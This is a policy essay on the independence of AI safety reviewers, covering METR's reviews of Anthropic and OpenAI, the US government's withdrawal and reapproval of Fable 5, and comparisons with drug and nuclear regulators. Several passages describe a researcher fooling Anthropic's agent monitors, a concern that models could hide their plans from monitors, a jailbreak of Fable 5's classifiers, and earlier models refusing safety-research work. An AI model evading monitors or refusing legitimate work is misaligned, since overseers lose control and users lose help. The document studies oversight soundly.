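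In its March review, METR raised the follow-up as a minor issue, because employees might have felt pressure to change their answers. When it reviewed the Risk Report's section on automated research, it saw the questionnaire and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 49% would have picked the same answer as one who put it at 1%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) adds that the survey's title and wording may have nudged employees towards saying that the model fell short.

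The FDA inspectors' findings became less informative when the inspectors returned to the same factory, but METR learned more about the survey the second time. METR also had new material to look at, so familiarity may still have affected its judgement.

METR again wrote two reviews. It removed one significant issue and one minor issue from the second because it expected Anthropic to correct the survey result. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only that evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research.

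An approver deciding before release would not have had data from those months of use. METR's agreement is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic's argument would have justified releasing the model.

METR also did not review the February Risk Report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. In its next Risk Report, in August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which led the company to revise its earlier assessment of some chemical and biological risks (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic had not noticed the gap before, and METR might not have found it either, but a reader who heard that METR had reviewed the February report could easily have assumed that the review covered those sections.

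### Payment and the right to veto

METR relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, although Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in an earlier fundraising appeal that it was open to such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. Developers still give METR free use of their models for evaluations and its other research, and Barnes acknowledged that METR was "not immune from conflicting incentives".

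METR doesn't depend on developers' fees the way the auditors in Gujarat depended on fees from factories, but it does need developers to keep inviting it. A company that dislikes a review can choose another evaluator next time, or none, and METR would lose access that it uses in much of its work. METR was still willing to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May 2026, so this pressure can't be overwhelming.

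METR worked under nondisclosure agreements, and Anthropic checked each review before publication. Anthropic made no changes to the first review. In March 2026, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6. The May review had no redactions. METR also assessed what Anthropic had withheld from its own sabotage reports. It found the redactions in the 2025 report reasonable on balance but recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the hidden information, and Anthropic added some details. The Opus 4.6 report had five redacted passages, and METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one with little downside.

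For both 2026 reviews, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, but it allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review never appeared. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to removing sensitive information. There is no sign that the veto right affected what METR wrote, but an evaluator that wants its work published has a reason to avoid provoking a veto.

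### Checking OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can't recall such a model if it turns out to be dangerous. Before the release, OpenAI therefore acted as an attacker might and trained the model to be as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. It then tested whether the result reached "High" capability, a threshold in its safety framework.

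METR commented on OpenAI's method while the company could still change it. It first reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's paper, which described trials on a different model, and then met the researchers. According to METR (2025), OpenAI limited recommendations to further tests or better ways of bringing out the model's dangerous abilities. Recommendations also had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

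METR made 17 recommendations, and by its count OpenAI adopted eight:

| Subject | Recommended | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Further tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

OpenAI counted nine recommendations as addressed, perhaps because it included one that METR considered only partly addressed. It told METR why it had declined the others and listed them in an appendix to the document it published with the model. The recommendation about safeguards was probably out of scope by then, because OpenAI's guidelines for the review no longer covered safeguards.

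Two of the adopted recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of spotting errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a new model's result on it could be important in deciding whether the model counted as High. METR asked for more checks on the test and for training on similar material. OpenAI fixed problems that had inflated models' scores and reran the test. It also added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to the model's training. The first change lowered the scores and the second could raise them, so METR's advice didn't simply help OpenAI reach the result it wanted.

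METR also asked OpenAI to state clearly what would make a model High. OpenAI replied that it judges this holistically, based on test results, possible threats and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. Setting a threshold in advance is useful, as in Henry and Ottaviani's model, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept to thresholds they haven't seen.

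OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its own account of the review. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the early draft and the published paper, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR complied and says that its conclusions didn't change. But an outsider would need to see those differences to judge how much the reviewers had shaped the work.

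### Government testers without a veto

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models before release, as the US government has done. Its staff try to get around a model's safeguards and tell the developer what worked, so it can fix the weaknesses. The institute cannot approve or block a release, so the developer decides which fixes are enough.

A safety case can also draw on the institute's experience. Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 said that earlier models had sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially in the institute's tests, and that the new model was much better in this respect. METR at first objected that the improvement showed little unless Anthropic knew its cause, but dropped the objection after Anthropic explained the cause privately. The institute also helps fund METR, so the two aren't entirely independent evaluators.

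### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use or release of the finished model (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

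*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes the procedure in more detail. After the training team writes the safety case, another employee writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team must respond to the report. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run at once.

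The dissent report gives one person the job of finding flaws, much like one of the two advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, and it comes early enough to change the training. But the critic works for OpenAI, and so does everyone with a veto. A research leader might also be judging a case from their own department. The individual vetoes are useful if at least one leader is more cautious than the others, but they do little if all the leaders are under the same pressure to finish the model.

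OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, so the power to approve remains within OpenAI's own organisation.

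### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The news site that published 卜's article also reported that month that OpenAI would let third parties assess safety while it was still training and developing its models. It is not clear how much of this either company had put in place by December.

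METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have detected the attacks almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors as the researcher did.

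An embedded evaluator could check much of what METR had to take on trust. It could interview people without waiting for volunteers, and compare records of failed experiments with the experiments in the safety case. It might also learn of a problem such as the gap in Anthropic's classifier before the company decided to disclose it.

The same access could make the evaluator less detached. After months in the office, it may accept assumptions that an outsider would question. For example, the test of Anthropic's monitors depends on models revealing their plans in text the monitors can read, and METR had argued in its sabotage reviews that a model might learn to avoid this. An evaluator who helps repair the monitors would also be a poor choice to certify them. Some evaluators may also hope for a job at the company, since AI developers pay very well. Barnes wrote that developers' rising salaries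 made it harder for METR to recruit.

METR has also written a whole assessment itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and all four companies took part. METR stated that, apart from any redactions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR chose the argument rather than suggesting improvements to a developer's draft, so it didn't have to judge a case it had helped revise, but someone else would have to check METR's own reasoning.

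### Proposed rules for auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a system of private auditors with deep access to developers' confidential information. To keep the auditors independent, they recommend:

- mandatory disclosure of financial relationships;
- standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor;
- cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction;
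- urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Auditors would also choose their own measures and criteria, whereas METR had to keep its recommendations on gpt-oss within OpenAI's limits. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft audit but should not unduly influence its conclusions. METR already meets the aim of the last recommendation in the list better than a paid auditor would, but an agreement that lets the developer veto publication falls well short of the spirit of the other recommendations.

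The proposal defines four levels of assurance, the first of which matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't feasible yet. They also want an official body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR or other organisations that assess AI developers, so they would be subject to these rules but could also gain work from them.

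The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, gives companies more discretion. It considers outside assessment a complement to a developer's internal safety work, not a replacement for it, and describes developers as choosing when to involve assessors and how deeply. It lists independent judgement among the qualities of a good assessment, but also thinks reviews of safety cases work best when reviewers and developers exchange repeated rounds of feedback.

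According to the Forum, outside assessors can confirm a developer's work, test the model with their own methods, or supplement the developer's team when it lacks people or expertise. Developers may combine these functions, so an assessor could confirm tests it had designed. This did not happen with gpt-oss, where METR helped improve the tests but left the conclusion about the model to OpenAI.

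## What happened when the US government reviewed AI models before release?

The US government can keep a model off the market, while METR can criticise a developer's safety case but has no such power. In June 2026, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Claude Fable 5 three days after release. It then worked with the company on a new safeguard and lifted the restriction 18 days later. All of this happened within a month of an executive order that made government review of AI models voluntary.

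### The June executive order

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives several departments 60 days to create a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities, such as the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

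The departments also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access.

A clause in the order makes clear that none of this authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The order doesn't call for developers to argue that a model is safe enough. The benchmark measures what a model can do, so a dangerous model could get the same designation with strong safeguards as with none. The order also doesn't specify what should happen if the government dislikes what it finds.

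An earlier draft of the executive order would have allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. METR took two weeks to send Anthropic its first review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. Thirty days is therefore probably long enough to find problems, but perhaps not to fix them and test the fixes.

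The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. ONR also judges reactor designs against its own expectations, but it publishes those expectations and its assessments, whereas the NSA's threshold is classified.

### Fable 5 goes offline

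Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Anyone could use Fable 5, so its safety depended heavily on classifiers that block dangerous requests.

Anthropic had deliberately set these classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It had expected people to find minor ways around the classifiers, but with this margin, the requests that get through should mostly be ones that would do little harm. A serious bypass would let through a whole class of harmful requests.

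Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service offers Anthropic's models, then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In safety-case terms, this finding was a defeater, but the two sides disagreed about how much of the case it defeated.

After the government learned of Amazon's report, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. The controls barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

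Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives conflicting accounts of that week, mostly from unnamed sources:

| | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Anthropic brushed off the government's concerns | Officials gave no details and asked for the model's withdrawal within 90 minutes |
| Repairs | Anthropic was unwilling to address the problem | Anthropic never refused to fix anything |
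| What the bypass opened up | The full cyber capabilities of Mythos 5 | A few minor flaws that other public models could also find |

The first two disagreements may be partly about words. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A company can refuse to withdraw a model while offering to repair it, and an official who wanted it withdrawn at once might call that unwillingness.

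The third disagreement matters more. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including a competitor's and a Chinese one, and those models found the same flaws. Every model it tried could also reproduce the code. These results are good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because an attacker could have tried the same technique on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but its post doesn't describe a test on harder tasks.

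### Two weeks of joint work

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington and held online meetings with officials every day, Fox Business reports. It trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it did so while "working closely with the government". The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

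The figure of 99% applies to one known technique. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with a probability of:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also looks for patterns of misuse, which could expose someone who keeps trying. But a classifier designed around one report might stop a new technique much less often.

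The Commerce Department eased its controls in stages. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove. Axios' *Scoop* reported soon afterwards that other agencies had decided Fable 5 could safely return, but that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

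*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic didn't keep its commitments. The conditions Sobhan lists are mostly about how the company will behave in future, and they don't include the classifier.

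### What the approval shows

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick said publicly that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. He didn't mention CAISI's results or say what standard the model had met.

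The government doesn't appear to have published an assessment of Fable 5, so CAISI's verdict is known only through the company that the verdict favoured. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* offers an innocent explanation, reporting that earlier in June officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the executive order. Without a published assessment, outsiders can't check how many attacks CAISI tried, how long it had, or what it thought of the technique in Amazon's report.

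If Anthropic's account is right, CAISI found the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, yet its own department had taken the model off the market because someone had got past them. Perhaps CAISI tested the safeguards only after the ban, or strong safeguards still weren't enough for a model with these capabilities. Or the government may have banned the model more because it had lost trust in Anthropic than because of the safeguards.

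The Commerce Department imposed the restriction, its testing unit, CAISI, checked the remedy, and its secretary announced the approval. The department probably worked on the remedy too, though Anthropic credits only "the government" for help with the classifier and doesn't name the officials involved. If CAISI's researchers were among them, they later tested their own work. Researchers biased toward their own work might have rated the classifier far above the old safeguards, but CAISI's apparently didn't. However, Anthropic had a strong incentive to report their praise for the safeguards it had built before the ban.

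HSE also judged a remedy that it had suggested for the EPR. But its objections are now public, and it kept questioning the remedy for years, whereas the review of Fable 5 took less than three weeks.

This was arguably competent supervision. The department acted on evidence from skilled outsiders. The classifier addressed the specific fault they had found, and a technical unit tested it. The Pentagon and the NSA also had a say, so Commerce couldn't just approve its own work. The department let a limited group use Mythos 5 first and kept the power to restore the controls. An aviation regulator might do much the same after discovering a fault in a new aircraft, and few people would object to it working with the manufacturer on the repair.

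Other facts make the process look more like a negotiation. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* describes "weeks of negotiation" and quotes Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official who once ran export controls, on the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The ban concerned foreigners, yet they could use Fable 5 again afterwards, and Axios found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department on that point. Both sides also had reasons to settle that were unrelated to the classifier. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and relied on federal contracts. The Pentagon had already declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Lutnick's stated aims in approving Fable 5 were alignment across the government and American leadership in AI, neither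 of which is the same as safety.

A negotiated remedy can also burden people who weren't part of the negotiation. Even before the ban, some security professionals had complained that Fable 5 blocked routine defensive work. If Anthropic is right that the bypass was minor, the new classifier made their work harder for little benefit, but if the administration is right, the classifier closed a serious gap.

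Whether the review was supervision or negotiation depends on whether the department would have kept the ban if the classifier had failed its tests. Outsiders cannot know this because no results or criteria were published. The approval shows that the agencies no longer objected to Fable 5, but it is weak evidence that the model was safer in July than in early June.

Anthropic blames part of the trouble on the lack of any agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. It is drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score a bypass on four things:

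- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easy it is to find.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first, based on Anthropic's own tests. Agreeing on a scale beforehand would make it harder for either side to exaggerate. But if governments adopt the scale, the companies they restrict will have written much of the test, which could lead to regulatory capture even if every later decision follows the rules.

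### Choosing OpenAI's first customers

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to government officials for about a month when it began a limited release on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The government approved each customer and limited the launch to about 20 companies. OpenAI had expected that it might have to release the model in stages, but it had not expected these restrictions.

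OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* puts this more mildly, describing the customers as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI supplied names and the government gave feedback. Such feedback is hard to ignore when the government has just taken a competitor's model off the market. But OpenAI had started working with the administration before the ban on Anthropic's models, so fear of the same treatment can't fully explain its cooperation.

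OpenAI accepted the arrangement but objected to making it the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees that it was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI has a commercial interest in selling to more customers, but it didn't object to testing itself, and said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. Anthropic had made a similar complaint on the day of the ban, when it called for a process set out in law.

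Approving customers is a different task from approving a safety case. If the government allows only 20 trustworthy companies to use a model, misuse becomes less likely even if the safeguards are poor. That may be a sensible precaution while testing continues, as it did during OpenAI's preview, but it is little evidence that the model is ready for everyone else. Nobody outside the government knew how it chose the companies. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry, a researcher on AI accountability, who called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime". Critics also pointed out that a company the government rejected would have no published criteria to rely on and no way to appeal.

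### A framework that few people can read

The framework was meant to make such decisions more regular. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework's tests assess how well models can hack. A developer could therefore complete them without anyone examining the risk of sabotage or biological weapons.

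The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. Altman did disclose that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, and called the process "productive". The public can infer from this that OpenAI was content, but the company could have been content whether the government had found serious faults and helped to fix them or had barely looked.

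*The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, argues that a secret review can't reassure anyone outside it. If the government clears a model, people may suspect favouritism, and if it restricts one, as it did with Fable 5, they may suspect a grudge. The writer accepts that some details should stay secret because they could help attackers, but sees no reason to hide the criteria or the definition of a covered model.

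Semafor's *View* is less critical of the secrecy, arguing that there is little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. It says the purpose is to give the government a head start in understanding new cyber capabilities, which the government would want to keep private anyway. That may well be the framework's main value, but if so, a developer shouldn't cite a completed review as evidence that its model is safe, and the public shouldn't treat the review as an approval.

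The large developers under review have read the framework, while developers of open-source models mostly haven't, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Hiding the rules from the public doesn't stop the companies that have read them from preparing for the test, and it gives those companies an advantage over smaller competitors that might face the same review later. Secrecy can also make a test harder to game, and the NSA may still keep the actual test questions from everyone.

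### Testing in Britain

In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which draws on a Politico report, quotes a senior official who said this was "because they're American companies". The administration also wanted time to secure American systems first. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

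Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. The institute had already tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The British institute is well placed to catch mistakes that American officials miss, because it has its own staff and tests and doesn't answer to the American government. It can still be useful if it tests a model second. For example, if American officials had helped repair a safeguard, the institute could test it without having been involved in the repair. But it would need access early enough for the developer to act on its findings, and a developer that has just satisfied its own government may be impatient to release the model.

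The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times article *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers can again share models with the institute before release. The institute still gets access only if developers are willing to share their models and, as the episode showed, the White House is willing to let them.

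### Who runs the American testing centre

CAISI's position has become less secure. In April 2026, the White House asked its new director to resign days after his appointment. He had worked at Anthropic, and some officials attributed the request to the company's feud with the administration, Hindustan Times reports. His replacement left after a few months. The centre later became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an order that federal agencies use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

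In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre about six months earlier. If the adviser and director accepted then, they already had some influence over the centre when it tested Fable 5.

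AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article relies on two anonymous former government officials. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. A White House official had told The Information that the move would solve coordination problems with the Commerce Department. This is plausible, given that several agencies had to agree on one model over the summer.

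The centre had also stopped publishing its research on the safety of AI systems, AP reports. It still issues guidance for developers, but the public can't use this to judge whether a particular model is safe. With the NSA and another agency, it wrote ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents get round their controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

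An evaluator can be independent of developers without being independent of politicians. The director's case could raise concerns about both, since he was a former Anthropic researcher and the White House removed him. An evaluator under political control could be harsh to a company the president dislikes and lenient to one he favours, even if no developer had ever paid or advised it. This White House also wants American companies to lead the world in AI, so political pressure may often favour the developers.

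The centre isn't fully independent of developers either. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. As part of its reconciliation with the government, Anthropic promised evaluators a large amount of computing power, technical staff to work beside them during tests, and evaluation tools. With so little money of its own, the centre would find this help hard to refuse and could come to depend on the companies it tests. OpenAI has also lobbied to preserve the centre's role. It may simply value competent evaluators, but its support doesn't show whether the centre is strict.

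Under a separate voluntary accord with the White House, six of the companies also agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Auditors that the companies choose and pay would depend less on the White House and more on the developers, like the auditors in Gujarat before the experiment.

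The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. The centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and restrictions on outside work keep them from relying on developers' money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The centres would be more independent of developers than of the government, because they already work for the agencies whose judgements they would be checking.

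## Which arrangements let a regulator advise and still decide independently?

A regulator that helps developers with their safety cases can keep its advisers out of the decision, bring in a second reviewer, fix its criteria before the tests, publish its advice, rotate its inspectors and protect staff who disagree. These precautions address different problems. Publishing advice, for example, lets outsiders know who suggested a safeguard, but it won't make an inspector any stricter about one she suggested herself.

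### Different people for advice and decision

One arrangement is to have different staff advise and decide. An inspector who suggested a classifier can't be lenient about it if she has no say in whether to accept it. The colleague who decides has never encouraged the developer, so he can reject the classifier without reversing his own advice. NIH divides the work in roughly this way for research grants. EMA, which advises drug companies and later assesses their medicines, only partly separated the two roles until the European Ombudsman looked into the matter.

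The Ombudsman oversees the EU's own institutions and often acts on complaints, but Emily O'Reilly, who then held the post, opened this inquiry in July 2017 on her own initiative. In her opening letter, the European Ombudsman (2017) accepted that early advice could benefit patients. She was concerned that it might also influence EMA's later decisions, or that the public might think so. She mentioned a company that had announced, when it applied, that its rapporteurs had already signalled support for the application. (Rapporteurs are the two committee members who lead the assessment of a medicine.)

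In its reply, the European Medicines Agency (2017) pointed out that EU law requires it to advise companies. It thought its existing safeguards dealt with the risk of bias. Its executive director, Guido Rasi, wrote that "no single person has the final say on a medicine's approval", since about 30 committee members discuss each medicine.

EMA's own staff already worked on either advice or assessment, according to the European Ombudsman's *Report on the meeting with the European Medicines Agency*. The scientific experts could work on both. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR* (2019) explains that two coordinators from EMA's advice working party lead the advice on each medicine. In about 10% of the assessments in 2017 and 2018, one of the rapporteurs had also been a coordinator for the same medicine. In one case each year, both rapporteurs had.

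EMA defended letting the same experts advise on a medicine and later assess it. It argued that some fields have few experts, so barring them from doing both jobs could harm public health. Complete separation requires four people for each medicine, two to lead the advice and two to lead the assessment. If only three people on EMA's panels understand a rare disease, either one of them does both jobs or someone less qualified does one.

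The argument is sound for such diseases, but it doesn't justify overlap in general. Rapporteurs must be committee members, and only about a fifth of the working party were. EMA could therefore often have avoided overlap by choosing coordinators from the rest of the working party.

Nearly all the national medicines agencies and companies that responded to the Ombudsman's consultation thought the existing safeguards were adequate. They also said that using the same experts for advice and evaluation makes EMA's view of a medicine more consistent. The national agencies nominate experts to EMA's committees, so they were partly defending their own arrangements.

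Many academics and civil society groups disagreed. They argued that experts might feel bound by their earlier advice and fear for their reputations if they changed their minds. CPME (2019), which represents European doctors, wanted EMA to bar anyone who had advised a company on a medicine from serving as a rapporteur for it. Applied Clinical Trials reports that the campaign group Health Action International cited allegations, supposedly from EMA staff, that companies used these early meetings to lobby the agency.

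O'Reilly did not think that collective decisions solved the problem, because the coordinators and rapporteurs write the drafts that everyone else discusses. She acknowledged that the committee sometimes disagrees with its rapporteurs, and her decision names no medicine that EMA approved because of an overlap. Her case rested on how people normally behave, and on what the public might reasonably suspect. She closed the inquiry with five suggestions, which were that EMA should:

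- separate advisers from assessors as far as possible;
- take earlier advice work into account when it appoints rapporteurs;
- make sure that at least one of the two rapporteurs had no prominent part in the advice;
- publish its reasons whenever it makes an exception;
- publish a detailed log of its advice on each medicine, with the experts' names.

EMA accepted most of this in November 2019. *EMA to Implement Ombudsman's Recommendations on Avoiding Bias* (Mezher, 2019) reports that the agency would keep a record of experts who had played a prominent part in giving advice and revise its procedures for appointing rapporteurs.

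The published procedures did not change until February 2025. Under EMA's *Procedural advice on CHMP/CAT/PRAC rapporteur/co-rapporteur appointment principles* (2025), a rapporteur should in principle not have been a coordinator for the same product. EMA can make an exception if nobody else has comparable expertise, but only for one of the two rapporteurs. EMA may have followed the rule before publishing it, but companies and patients could not have relied on it then.

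This is a sensible compromise because it needs three experts instead of four. Its main weakness is that it applies only to individuals. Committee members rely on the scientific staff of their national agencies, and the rule on coordinators doesn't stop EMA from replacing a coordinator with a colleague from the same agency. That colleague may know who gave the advice and be reluctant to contradict a friend.

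A wider reform of EU medicines law is expected to go further. It will separate the European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) advice more clearly from its assessments, according to Pharma Focus Europe's *European Commission and Parliament reach landmark political agreement*. The transition period is expected to last until 2028, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*.

There is little direct evidence that separation leads to better decisions. EMA's old overlaps could provide some, but there were few of them. If 10% of about 110 opinions a year (roughly EMA's total in 2025) involved an overlap, that would be 11 medicines a year. If EMA approved 90% of those medicines and 80% of the rest, researchers would need about eight years of decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would then have to work out whether the rapporteurs had been lenient or had given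 good advice.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch mistakes whatever their cause, while separating advisers from assessors prevents only one bias. In the invented example of 1,000 safety cases, adding a second reviewer cut false approvals from 90 to 18, assuming the two reviewers made their mistakes independently. EMA's compromise applies this idea by having each rapporteur assess the data with a separate team. If one of them led the advice, the other can notice what the first has stopped questioning.

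Since 1957, US law has provided for a second review of nuclear reactors, in addition to the one by the regulator's own staff. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reviews applications for reactor licences and publishes its reports, but the regulator doesn't have to follow them.

Congress gave the committee this role after a dispute in 1956. The committee had advised the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, that there wasn't yet enough evidence that an experimental reactor could operate safely at a site near Detroit. The commission let a company start building the reactor anyway and refused to publish the committee's report. The new law made the committee's reports public and required it to review every power reactor.

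The committee can also find faults late in a review, after years of assessment. In 2020, it raised a concern about a small reactor designed by the company NuScale. In some accidents, steam would condense and flow back to the core as water containing too little boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep the nuclear reaction shut down. NuScale modified its design in response. This single example doesn't establish how often the committee finds something the staff have missed.

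The members read the staff's draft evaluation and question both the staff and the applicant before the review ends. Reading the draft saves them from repeating all the work, but they may also adopt the staff's view of which questions matter. To avoid this, a second reviewer could read the developer's case first and write down their main doubts before opening the staff's evaluation.

A second reviewer takes time and money, and keeps experts from other work. These resources are wasted if the reviewer signs off on the safety case without reading it, as happened with the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. Publishing the reviewer's report makes it harder to sign without reading, because the public can see whether the report says anything specific.

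### Criteria fixed in advance

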